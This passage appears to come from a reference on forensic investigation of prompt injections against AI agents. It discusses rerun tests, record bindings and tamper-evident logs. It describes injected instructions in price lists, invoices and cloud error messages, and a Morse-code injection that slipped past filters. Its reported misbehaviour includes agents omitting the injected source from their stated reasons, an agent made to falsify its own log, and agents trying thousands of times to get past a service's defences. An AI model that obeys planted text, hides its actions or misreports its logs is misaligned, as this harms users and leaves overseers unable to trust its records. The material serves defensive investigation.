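The most direct test is to restore the agent to its state just before it opened the price list, give it a copy with the same prices but no instructions, and see whether it still sends the file. The retailer would also have to repeat the run with the original list. If the agent sends the file again with the original but never with the clean copy, that is much stronger evidence of cause than any reading of the transcript could provide.

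Replacing a suspect price list with a clean copy is a better test than removing it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, avoids deleting steps because doing so puts the system in a situation it would not normally encounter. An agent that has to update prices without a price list might search old emails for one and read something else that changes its behaviour.

Replacing the customer file with an empty one would also prevent the leak, although the file was what was stolen, not the source of the instructions. Yao and colleagues raise this objection to rerunning in general, because legitimate content often affects a harmful action. A rerun shows which content the action depended on, but the investigator still has to compare that content with what the user authorised.

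#### How many runs

A model can respond differently to the same input, so one rerun of each version proves little. If planted text works 30% of the time, it will fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). An investigator needs nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it work once. Yun and colleagues ran each version only twice in their removal test, which never reproduced the harm.

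*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that reruns an agent many times from a chosen step and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a margin of error. The software can also rerun from every step in turn to find where the run went wrong. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer's message containing an injection and issues a refund. The refund call only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier, so blaming that call would miss the point at which the agent was hijacked.

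#### Why an irrelevant step can look decisive

Rerunning from an early step also reruns every later step, and those may turn out differently. Mahale uses a small invented system to show how misleading this can be. The opening step has no effect. A retrieval step then produces a value a₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call produces a₃, which copies a₁ nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is y = ½a₁ + ½a₃.

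Suppose the recorded run had a₁ = 1 and a₃ = 1, so y = 1. Rerunning from the retrieval step gives an average outcome of 0.5, a change of −0.5. Rerunning from the useless opening step also gives an average of 0.5, because the retrieval happens again afterwards. The two steps appear equally important.

One remedy is to keep the later chance events from the recorded run and change only the step under test. The measured effect of the opening step is then exactly zero, as it should be. But in the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the value, the measured effect of the retrieval step can also be zero. If a₁ was 1 and a₃ was 0, then y was 0.5, and changing a₁ to 0 turns a₃ into 1 and leaves y at 0.5. The retrieval affected the outcome by two routes that cancelled each other out. An investigator who finds no effect in one reconstructed run therefore can't conclude that the step did nothing.

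Shah instead blames the last step at which a fresh decision could still have changed the outcome. Mahale used 60 simulated runs to compare this rule with one that blames the step with the largest effect. Shah's rule identified the final tool call every time, while the other identified the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the first is the last chance to change the outcome and the second is the step that most affected it. The second is usually more useful for source tracing, since planted text normally enters through a retrieval.

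Both papers test their methods on small artificial systems with known answers. Shah's demonstrations also use imitation tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects. So the retailer would have to build a fake mail server, or the test might send the customer file to the stranger again.

#### When the copy differs from the original

A rerun is informative only if the restored agent behaves like the one that caused the harm. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this with saved states from a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed set of actions, so any difference had to come from the environment.

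Researchers restored each of 24 saved states five times. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position as well, every copy matched the original. An investigator who only checks that several reruns agree could therefore be studying behaviour that didn't occur in the original run.

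The model also adds variation. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model, none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched, even though they had asked for the same random seed. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, but Shah also warns that hosted models vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Reruns also diverge quickly from the recorded run. In the hosted test, 52 of 56 calls came after the rerun had diverged, so they had no recorded counterpart.

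Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should attribute an agent's behaviour to something in its history without either rerunning the agent or using a method validated against reruns. They also want researchers to report how closely the restored agent matches the original, a step missing from all the earlier methods they reviewed. This is a sensible standard for claiming cause. Many companies won't be able to meet it, because the vendor has since changed the model or nobody saved the agent's state. They can still report what the records show, as long as they don't call it proof of cause.

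### Whether the record supports the finding

An investigator can also name the right source without evidence for it. Suppose the agent's transcript includes a note that it sent the email based on an input called "in-3". The note is useful only if the retailer also stored a record linking "in-3" to the exact item it names. Otherwise, "in-3" could be the price list, the employee's request or another email.

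Yun and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 64 cases from the saved runs of their simulated bank. Each case concerns one action and one value the agent used in it, such as an account number. The researchers had asked the agents to list the inputs behind each action. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators and tried to trace where the value came from. A program determined the correct answers from the complete logs.

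#### The payment example

In one case, an agent opens a bill that includes the recipient's account number, and the log stores the bill's contents as act-01.result. In its next action, the agent sends money to that account and cites in-3 as the basis for the payment. Which records contained the account number before the payment is a separate question from which of those records the agent cited.

The answer to the first question is the set of all outside records that the agent received before the action and that include the value. Yun and colleagues call this set H. Here H = {act-01.result}. The payment confirmation also includes the account number, but the agent received it after the action, so it can't be a source.

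The answer to the second question is a smaller set, J. If B is the list of identifiers that the agent cited, and m is the table that links each identifier to a record, then

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B}.

J contains the records that include the value and that the agent cited. The table links in-3 to act-01.result, so J = {act-01.result}. If an old email had contained the same account number, H would have two members, but J would still contain only the bill.

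Without the table, an investigator can work out H but not J. Sonnet correctly named the bill as the cited record both with and without the table, but without it the answer was a guess, because nothing in the evidence Sonnet received linked in-3 to the bill.

#### Results with and without the table

The table was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, the answer was clear without the table because the agent had cited nothing or no earlier record contained the value.

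| Answers in the 28 cases | Luna, no table | Luna, with table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 0 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Rightly declined to answer | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsupported assertion | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Unsupported but correct | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Other error | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row is a subset of the third. Without the table, Sonnet made 26 unsupported assertions in 28 cases, and 22 of them were correct, so it would have scored well on a test that counted only correct answers. Over all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the complete record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number justified by the available evidence from 26 to 49.

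An investigator in a real case has no answer key, so they couldn't tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones. Asking a second model doesn't solve this, because two models can agree by making the same plausible assumption. In 11 cases, both models gave the same correct answer without the evidence to support it.

A simple program did better than either model. It searched for the value, looked up the identifiers in the table, and returned no answer if the table was missing. It made no mistakes in the 64 cases. Investigators who want to know which record an agent cited should therefore use a search and a lookup, and keep language models for questions that need interpretation.

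The study shows that an investigator can't reliably reconstruct a lost link by reasoning about it later, so agent frameworks need to save each link as the agent runs. Because the researchers removed the tables themselves, the study doesn't show how often real products lose these links.

For the retailer, the wording of a finding should depend on which records it has:

| What the retailer has | What it can report |
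|---|---|
| The stranger's address appears in the price list, and in nothing else the agent read before the email | The price list is the only recorded source of the address |
| The price list also contains instructions to send customer data there | The agent did what the planted text asked |
| The agent cited an input, and a stored link shows that it was the price list | The agent gave the price list as a basis for the email |
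| The leak recurs in reruns with the original list and not with a clean copy | The planted text caused the leak in the reruns, and probably in the original run |

### The agent's stated reasoning

Reasoning that an agent records before it acts is valuable evidence because it predates the investigation and may contain a detail that came from only one source. If the retailer's transcript showed the agent planning to send the file because the supplier's document required it, most people would conclude that the document caused the action.

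Yet a model's account of its reasons can leave out what influenced it. Yun and colleagues tried attack text from published research in 54 further runs, four of which produced an incident with a traceable source. In all four, the agent's list of inputs for its first unauthorised action omitted the record that carried the planted text, although two of the agents had cited that record earlier. An investigator who checked only that list would have missed the source.

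An attacker can also try to influence the explanation. In one part of the bank campaign, the planted text told the agent to conceal what it was doing. In another, the text was meant to make the agent blame a harmless record, but it never reached an agent in 214 runs, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Wang, Geng and colleagues similarly argue against asking a model to name the passages behind its answer, because planted text can make it name the wrong ones.

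AgentTracer partly guards against this by using a stated decision only if it matches a tool call that ran. This check confirms that the agent did what it had planned, but not why. If the agent's reasoning points to the wrong document, AgentTracer may trace the attack to that document. The retailer should therefore treat the reasoning as evidence to be checked against the price list, the tool calls and, if possible, a rerun.

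### Accuracy outside the laboratory

An investigator can't assume that AgentTracer would find the source in 94% of real cases, because its main test used only successful attacks, and every log contained a known harmful action and a single correct entry point. The choice of test can greatly affect a tool's results. NeuroTaint did well on its creators' benchmark, but when Yao and colleagues ran it on 100 of their attacks, it detected 98% of the attacks and found only 40% of the injection points. The two tests measured different things, but the 40% figure is the relevant one for a retailer that wants to know which document to delete.

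The mix of attacks in a test can also affect which source appears most dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a public collection of attacks on agents in which 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed text that had arrived in a response from an outside service. That figure mostly reflects the collection's design, since 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so it is weak evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

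False positives are a more serious gap. In 100 logs without injections, Yao and colleagues found that AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) as unauthorised. They didn't run the full trace on harmful actions that were ordinary mistakes, so nobody knows how often it would wrongly trace one to a document. In the catalogue of real incidents by Wang, Alam and colleagues, only two of 72 cases of harm were prompt injections. If a tracing tool wrongly attributed 5% of the other 70 to outside content, it would produce three or four false findings, more than the number of real injections.

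AgentTracer also assumes that the agent did something unauthorised, which investigators may not know. Even in the simulated bank, it remained unclear whether the agent had done so in 277 of 694 runs, and in 22 of 48 in a follow-up. The retailer's case is easier to decide, because no reasonable reading of a request to update prices includes sending customer data to a stranger. But if the caterer's customer had told the agent to "deal with the caterer's emails", paying a deposit might have been part of the job, and tracing the account number to an email wouldn't settle whether the agent had been hijacked.

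## Finding out who planted the content

Suppose reruns have confirmed that the price list caused the leak. The retailer can delete the list and tighten the agent's permissions without knowing who wrote the hidden instructions. But it needs to know who wrote them if it wants to claim damages, give the police a suspect or decide whether to keep buying from the supplier. Most of the evidence of who wrote them is in other companies' records.

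### From the text to a person

| Step | What it proves | Who holds the record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix where the content came from | A particular mail system or web server delivered it at a particular time | The retailer, its mail provider, a web archive | Whether the sender wrote the text |
| List who could write there | Who the possible authors are | The owner of the site or document | Which of them did it |
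| Find the account or server that wrote it | Somebody used this account to add the text | The platform or hosting company | Who was using the account |
| Find who controls the account | A person or organisation had access at the time | The platform, an internet provider, a bank | Whether somebody else also had access |

Suppose the price list came attached to an email from the supplier's address. Many mail systems add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages. If the signature is valid and covers the attachment, the supplier's mail system almost certainly sent the file, and nobody altered it on the way. This rules out a stranger who forged the supplier's address, but not one who stole an employee's password.

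The supplier can say who was able to edit the price list. If ten employees and a freelance designer had access, all 11 are possible authors, and so is anyone who had one of their passwords. The "author" field inside the file is poor evidence because anyone can change it. The edit history kept by an online document service is better evidence, since users normally can't rewrite it. It might show that the designer's account added the hidden lines at 02:10 on Sunday.

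The service's sign-in records may include the internet address that the edit came from. An internet provider can match the address to a subscriber, but will usually do so only for the police or a court. Even then, the subscriber may be an office with 50 employees or a service that hides its customers' locations. If the sign-in came from a country the designer has never visited, someone more likely stole the designer's password. A sign-in from the designer's usual laptop would make the designer the main suspect, although malware on the laptop could leave the same record.

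Account records are especially misleading when an attack spreads by itself. *AI Agent Traps*, Arslan's list of 20 cases, describes SANDWORM_MODE, a self-replicating program that spread through the npm registry. It stole credentials by planting instructions in tool descriptions that coding assistants read. An account that published an infected package could therefore belong to an earlier victim. Investigators may be unable to trace even a plainly hostile account to its owner. In the Cline case, for example, nobody has publicly identified the owner of the account that opened the planted issue.

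The retailer can't compel outside companies to hand over their records, and those companies may delete them within weeks. On the first day, it should write to the supplier and the document service and ask them to preserve the edit history and sign-in records, even if only the police can obtain them later. It shouldn't try to break into the stranger's email account or server, because that would be a crime in many countries.

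### The Alibaba Cloud responses

At the start of December 2026, a developer traced planted text to Alibaba Cloud's servers within days, and the company then admitted sending it. The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had an AI agent running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). After about an hour, calls to the company's computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail.

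Some of the errors contained about 7,000 characters of English text addressed to the agent. The text requested the user's login name, the email address attached to his code changes, his public internet address and the location of his project's code. It also requested the agent's name, model, task, operating instructions, limits and available tools. Alibaba Cloud needed none of this to answer the queries.

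The text could have come from a tampered copy of the tool, or from something on the developer's computer or network that rewrote the traffic. To check, he repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, a cryptographic credential that ties a server to a domain. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. Someone intercepting the traffic could normally pass that check only if the developer's Mac trusted a substitute certificate, and he found no extra one installed.

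He also got the text with a different client, so a tampered copy of the official tool couldn't explain it. But it appeared only when the request included the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. When he changed the string slightly, the ordinary errors came back. This suggests that a rule on the server determined which requests received the text.

The checks are good evidence that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's systems, but not that the company had approved it. An intruder on its servers could have sent the same text under the same certificate. The checks were also run on one person's machine, and another forum user failed to reproduce the response.

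That failure is weak evidence against the developer, because the other user may have sent a different identifying string. According to Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode*, a manual page for the tool, versions from 3.5.0 onward add a marker to the string when the tool detects that it is running inside a common AI agent. The marker's stated purpose is troubleshooting and call statistics, and users can change it or turn it off. This could explain the failure, but the page doesn't connect the marker with the December responses. The marker also doesn't prove that the caller is an agent, since anyone can copy the string.

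#### The company's explanation

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed on the Chinese platform Weibo that it had sent the responses. It said a user's frequent calls through an agent had triggered a risk-control policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt about the task's environment. According to the company, this was meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only if it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

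The company's admission is strong evidence that it wrote the text, because it had nothing to gain from a false one. Its account of the purpose is weaker evidence, since any company would want to claim a harmless purpose. The account is also incomplete. Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, but as The Hacker News points out, the developer received the text in reply to a single request. Alibaba Cloud may have flagged his account or internet address after his earlier hour of heavy use. Sending the same request from a new account on another network could have tested this, but the test may no longer work if the company has kept its promise.

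The text's author is known, but it is unclear whether any agent complied. The developer sent none of the information and never contacted the address given in the text. There is no public evidence that another agent did either. Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received any data, and it doesn't seem to have made a further statement by 5 December. Customers who ran the tool through an agent can search their transcripts for the text, then check whether the agent contacted that address afterwards.

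### Following the money

When a hijacked agent pays somebody in cryptocurrency, anyone can see the transfer, but often nobody can name the recipient. This is almost the reverse of Alibaba Cloud's evidence.

Arslan describes a theft involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a bot that makes cryptocurrency transactions on request. Somebody reportedly hid an instruction in Morse code. Filters that checked plain text missed it, and Grok decoded it and acted on it. Arslan's entry relies on an article by the security company NeuralTrust and gives no amount, transaction or wallet address, so the hijacking is unconfirmed and still needs checking. It is also unclear from the entry whether the thief sent the message to Grok directly. If so, the thief was Grok's user and the message was not third-party content for Grok, though Grok's decoded reply might have been third-party content for Bankrbot.

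A cryptocurrency's public ledger could add evidence in such a case. Suppose the email to the caterer's customer had contained a cryptocurrency address instead of a bank account number, and the agent had sent $500 there. The ledger would list the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. If the receiving address matched the one in the email, the customer could show that the money went where the email directed it, though the ledger wouldn't show why the agent paid.

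It also wouldn't contain a name. A person can create thousands of addresses without identifying themselves. If the $500 moves to a second address an hour later, the thief may have paid somebody else or moved the money between their own wallets. Investigators can group addresses that seem to have the same owner, for example because money from them is repeatedly spent together, but this inference can be wrong.

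The trail is most useful if it reaches an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because many exchanges must check their customers' identities. Exchanges often pool customers' deposits, so the public trail may end at a shared wallet. Only the exchange could then tell from its internal records whose account received the $500, and it will usually release those records only to the police or under a court order. The verified customer may also have sold the account or lent it to a criminal.

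With a bank transfer, the customer can't follow the money beyond the first account, but the bank that holds that account should know who opened it. A cryptocurrency payment is easier to follow but often harder to connect to a person. In both cases, the person who received the money may not have written the planted instructions. Criminals can buy tools that generate planted text, and an author could even insert an innocent person's payment address to frame them.

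### How investigators name the wrong party

If strangers can post on a website, its owner is often not the person who planted the content. Arslan describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna, which reads the shop's Google reviews when deciding what to stock. Customers discovered that they could get Luna to act on a review by wording it as an instruction. Google hosts the reviews, but neither Google nor the shop wrote them, so an investigator would need Google's account records to identify a reviewer. The reviewers may not have been malicious, since asking a shop to stock a product is normally harmless.

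Similar wording on two sites is weak evidence of a shared author, because people copy planted instructions from a small number of templates. A shared server is also weak evidence, because the sites may belong to unrelated customers of a large hosting company. A shared payment account is stronger evidence, particularly if nobody had published its number before the second site used it.

Researchers are easy to mistake for attackers because they often use the same techniques. Amir (2026), in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, reports that agents Tencent was testing tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service while trying to find out which zoo gate people use. Researchers hid a message for the agents, and the agents replied. Someone who had only the agents' logs could have mistaken the hidden message for an attack on Tencent.

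Lists of incidents can cause the same mistake. Arslan's "real-life incidents" include EchoLeak and the Comet flaw, and anyone searching for the attacker in those cases would find the researchers who reported them. Before accusing somebody, an investigator should look for a published disclosure and ask the suspected person privately. Saying they are a researcher is not enough to clear them, because an attacker could say the same. Messages sent to the vendor before the event and written permission to run the test are better evidence.

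#### Anti-abuse measures

Someone who tries to collect private data may be trying to stop abuse, even if the attempt looks malicious. Alibaba itself objected to suspected data collection five months before its cloud division's responses came to light. Caixin's *阿里将全面禁用Anthropic编程模型 后者此前承认隐藏代码监控账号* (2026) reported on 3 July that Alibaba would ban its staff from using Claude Code because of a suspected backdoor. According to *Claude Code内置监控后门引发信任崩塌* (钟, 2026), the program checked users' time zones and network settings to identify those in China, and hid the result in ordinary requests to Anthropic.

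An Anthropic engineer acknowledged the code and said it was meant to catch unauthorised access through proxies and distillation, in which somebody trains a rival model on Claude's answers. The engineer added that Anthropic had begun removing it. The code was part of Claude Code itself, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. The word "backdoor" implies a hostile purpose that the code alone doesn't establish.

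Alibaba also had some reason to identify agents, as Tencent's attempts on its map service show. This makes the cloud division's explanation more believable, but doesn't justify everything it requested. An agent's name and the user's internet address could plausibly help a company recognise automated abuse. It is harder to see why Alibaba Cloud needed the agent's full instructions or the location of a customer's code, and the user had not agreed to provide either. An investigator can report that Alibaba Cloud wrote the text and requested more than the stated purpose seems to require, without claiming that the company meant to steal the data.

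## What agent frameworks should keep

Many of the gaps in these investigations come from records that nobody saved, such as the log of Cline's triage agent. An agent framework could save most of these records, because it assembles the model's input and runs the tool calls.

### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident, which may lie in how a developer built the system, in the situation the agent met, or in how the agent handled what it read. To tell these causes apart, investigators need three groups of information. Ezell and colleagues divide each group into what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask for it.

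| Group | In the report | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, or parts that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the framework's other components, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings | Internal documentation, change logs and, in severe cases, access to the system itself |
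| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, and the tool's state before and after |

In the EchoLeak case, for example, outsiders can't tell without Copilot's logs whether the model mistook a stranger's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as a stranger's and complied anyway. A developer might fix these two failures in different ways.

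A company can report an incident without publishing its customers' mail if it publishes only part of the record and keeps the rest private. But readers of the report can't tell whether the company kept the rest. The company could reduce this problem by listing a hash of each private file in the report, so that investigators can later check that they received the same files.

The framework also needs additions for hijackings. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, recommends recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, how agents delegate work, and what they send each other. Memory records can reveal tampering, and delegation records can help investigators find where a breach began.

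Recent guidance on managing the risks of agents includes a principle of auditability, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and afterwards. The framework's developer has to build the logging, the deployer has to configure and protect it, and whoever coordinates several agents has to keep their records consistent. This division of responsibilities doesn't specify which records are enough.

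### When a claim can be checked

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) starts from the claims that companies make about their agents. In one invented example, a law firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim until the firm specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

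Zhao rewrites the claim to be that a person approved the recipient and the attachment before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway. If the server's log is complete and has no approval for even one such email that the gateway shows the agent sent, the claim is false. To support the claim, the firm has to account for every email in the month. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable".

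According to Zhao, auditing agents requires three things beyond ordinary audit practice. Something other than the agent must record its actions. An approval must apply to the exact details of the action. Auditors must check whether a log is complete separately from checking whether anyone has altered it.

The independent record is needed because an agent can leave actions out of its own log. Suppose an agent sent two approved emails in March. If it had also sent a third without approval and not logged it, the log would be identical, so no rule based only on the log could distinguish the two cases. Zhao proves this on the assumption that whatever writes the independent record is accurate and outside the agent's control.

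The condition on approvals matters especially for hijackings. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the permission server had no matching approval. The confirmation proves only that the window recorded a click under somebody's account. A hijacked agent could ask its user to approve "the payment" without showing the new payee, so a useful approval record has to include what the person saw.

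Existing records often fail these tests. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records also had gaps when there was no attacker. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, this and a similar problem left tool calls missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs, with nothing in those records to alert an investigator.

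### A minimum evidence set

The set below is this reference's own synthesis of these proposals and the cases in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Item | Question it answers | Case or study that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model input | What did the model receive before it chose the action? | EchoLeak, where the public record contains neither the email nor the prompts |
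| Origin and hash of each content item | Where did this text come from, and is this copy the same? | Khodayari and colleagues, who found that about a third of the planted instructions in ordinary page elements had gone within months |
| Record bindings | Which record does an identifier name? | Yun and colleagues, whose AI investigators mostly guessed when the link was missing |
| Tool arguments and results | What exactly did the agent do, and what came back? | Dai and colleagues, who found tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records |
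| Identity and permissions used | Which account and credential did the agent use? | Cline, whose staff deleted the wrong npm token |
| Approvals | Who or what allowed this action, with these details? | Zhao's invented law firm |
| Versions and settings | What would somebody have to restore to repeat the run? | Wang, Alam and colleagues, who got several attacks to work only after restoring a missing product detail |
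| Memory writes | Could planted text affect a later session? | Yao and colleagues, who had to trace such text back to an earlier session |
| Outside effects | What changed outside the agent? | METR, which found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts |

The record of an item's origin should include its address or sender, the time and the tool call that fetched it. It should also include whether the item came from the user, the operator or a third party, which OpenTelemetry's label for tool results doesn't show. For versions, Kainan and Hershman usefully separate the model the software requested from the model that ran, since a provider may direct a request to a different one.

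A framework should keep whatever model reasoning it receives and is allowed to store, because the reasoning helps tools such as AgentTracer link tool calls. The set doesn't require this reasoning, which many customers can't get in full.

Much of this is practical today. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw on a test machine and compared the disk before and after each action. They found full session transcripts with tool calls, earlier copies of the settings, and memory files. But some runtime logs were in a temporary folder, where they can easily disappear.

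### A sample record

Suppose a bakery chain uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An employee, Marta Costa, asks it to pay the week's invoices below €2,000. The flour supplier's PDF invoice shows the supplier's usual bank account, but it also contains a hidden instruction for any software that reads it to use a different account. The agent saves the new account and pays €1,840 into it.

A record of the payment could look like this:

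| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact model input | Items 01 to 13, in that order, with a hash of the whole input |
| User's request | Item 03, from Marta Costa at 09:02:10: pay this week's supplier invoices below €2,000 |
| Content, origin and hash | Item 09, a PDF attached to an email from the flour supplier's address; third party; fetched by tool call 3 at 09:02:41; hash 5e1c… |
| Record binding | "in-3" means item 09 |
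| Memory write | Tool call 5 changed the supplier's saved account from the one ending 4417 to one ending 9032, citing in-3 |
| Tool arguments and result | Tool call 6 at 09:03:05: pay €1,840 to the account ending 9032, citing in-3; result: accepted, payment 88213 |
| Identity and permissions | The agent's own bank login, acting for Marta Costa, with a limit of €2,000 per invoice |
| Approval | No person; a setting that allows payments below €2,000, which the finance manager turned on in September |
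| Versions and settings | Framework 4.2, standing instructions version 12, the model requested and the model used |
| Outside effect | The bank's log: payment 88213, €1,840 to the account ending 9032 at 09:03:07 |

**What was asked?** Costa asked the agent to pay invoices below a certain amount. She didn't ask it to change a supplier's details.

**What came in?** The stored copy of item 09 contains the printed account and the hidden instruction. If its hash matches that of the attachment on the mail server, the agent received the same file that was sent from the supplier's address.

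The agent changed the saved account and then made the payment. It cited "in-3" both times, and the record binding shows that "in-3" was the invoice.

**Who authorized the action.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends tracing who passed authority to whom separately from where the content came from. The finance manager's setting and Costa's request gave the agent authority to pay €1,840 to the flour supplier. The new account came from the invoice, whose author had no authority to change the bakery's records. It would be harder to tell whether the agent had authority to use that account if it had been the only one on the invoice, because a request to pay a bill normally lets the agent take the payee's details from the bill.

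**With what effect?** The bank's log shows that €1,840 left the bakery's account. The account details saved in the agent's memory are still wrong, so next week's flour payment would go to the same stranger even if staff had deleted the email. Without a record of the memory write, staff could easily miss this.

The record includes most of what the bakery would need for a rerun, but it doesn't identify who wrote the hidden text or prove that the text caused the payment.

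### How much storage this takes

Saving the exact input sounds expensive because an agent sends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose a run has 40 model calls and the input grows by 2,500 tokens each time, reaching 100,000 at the last call. Full copies of every input would contain

2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,500 × 820 = 2,050,000 tokens.

At four bytes a token, that is about 8.2 MB, nearly all of it repetition. A framework can instead store each item once and keep an ordered list of the items in each model call's input. The text then takes up 0.4 MB (100,000 tokens at 4 bytes each). If each call adds two items, the 40 lists contain about 1,640 references, which add about 0.05 MB at 32 bytes each.

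If the text grows steadily over a run of *n* calls, full copies take (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space as storing the text once, so references save more on longer runs. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would need about 3 TB a year for full copies, but only about 165 GB with references. Images and original PDF files would add to both totals.

To make the shorter version reliable, the framework should store a hash of each complete input, so that an investigator can rebuild the input from the list and check that it is identical. When compaction replaces older messages with a summary, the framework should also save the summary as a new item and list the items it replaced. Otherwise an investigator could not trace a planted instruction to its paraphrase in the summary.

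A customer can save only the input it sends. If the provider adds text on its own servers, as OpenAI does with Codex, it would have to keep that text or return it to the customer.

### What a sealed log can prove

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Agent Flight Recorder for disputes in which one side may have edited the log. For each action, it records eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
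- the automatic checks and their results
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed
- the sources that the agent had read
- the software versions
- any delegation from another agent

Each entry also contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the payee in entry 6, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 7. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry too. Anyone who had saved a later entry's hash before the change could detect this.

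A hash chain alone can't protect its last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. In tests at ten positions in a log, the chain exposed edits and deletions at all but the last. Agent Flight Recorder therefore combines the hashes of each batch of 100 entries into a single hash, which exposed the tampering at all ten positions. It also publishes a 32-byte hash for each batch on a blockchain, so that a company can't later produce a different, internally consistent version of the log.

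Recording an action typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so keeping these records adds little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Most companies don't need a blockchain, though. The researchers acknowledge that an independent timestamping service may be simpler if both sides already trust it.

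None of this shows that the log is complete. If the bakery's payment never reaches the recorder, no entry is made, so the chain has no broken link. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider and making aider falsify its own record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

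The researchers had much more success with a second log, written by separate software that aider and the other agents could not change. It recorded the traffic between the agent and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. In one set of tests, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison does need tuning, since on an earlier set the rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers exempted some kinds of harmless text. All the runs were coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so longer office work may cause new problems.

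The bank already keeps a second log of the bakery's payments. The provider could do the same for the model's input and output. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their own log exactly. A framework can make such comparisons easy by sending the same identifier to the bank and the provider and storing it with the tool call.

### Privacy, secrets and cost

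A complete log is also a valuable target. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps login tokens and API keys in the same hidden folder as its transcripts, so a user who sends an investigator the whole folder also sends those credentials. Frameworks should store credentials elsewhere and log only an identifier for each one. Before saving tool results, they should also search them for passwords and mark each place where they removed one. Separate hashes of the original and redacted text would let investigators check both versions.

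Hashing doesn't make private data anonymous. There are few enough possible phone numbers, for example, that somebody could hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, prevents this as long as the secret is safe.

Encryption can limit how much an investigator sees. Agent Flight Recorder gives every entry its own key, so a company can open three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But it derives those keys from a key for the whole batch, and anyone who obtains the batch key can read all 100 entries in that batch. To delete one person's data, the company has to destroy or replace the batch key, because otherwise it could derive the deleted entry's key again.

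Zero-retention contracts keep sensitive text off the provider's servers, but they also remove the provider as a second source of evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that providers approve customers for these contracts, which could reduce misuse. That approval helps little with hijackings, where the customer is the victim. A company with such a contract should keep its own copy of the agent's input and output, preferably recorded by separate software that the agent can't alter.

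Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit retention, because storage is cheap. The periods below are also this reference's proposal, and the law may require longer or shorter ones.

| Records | Keep for | Who can open them |
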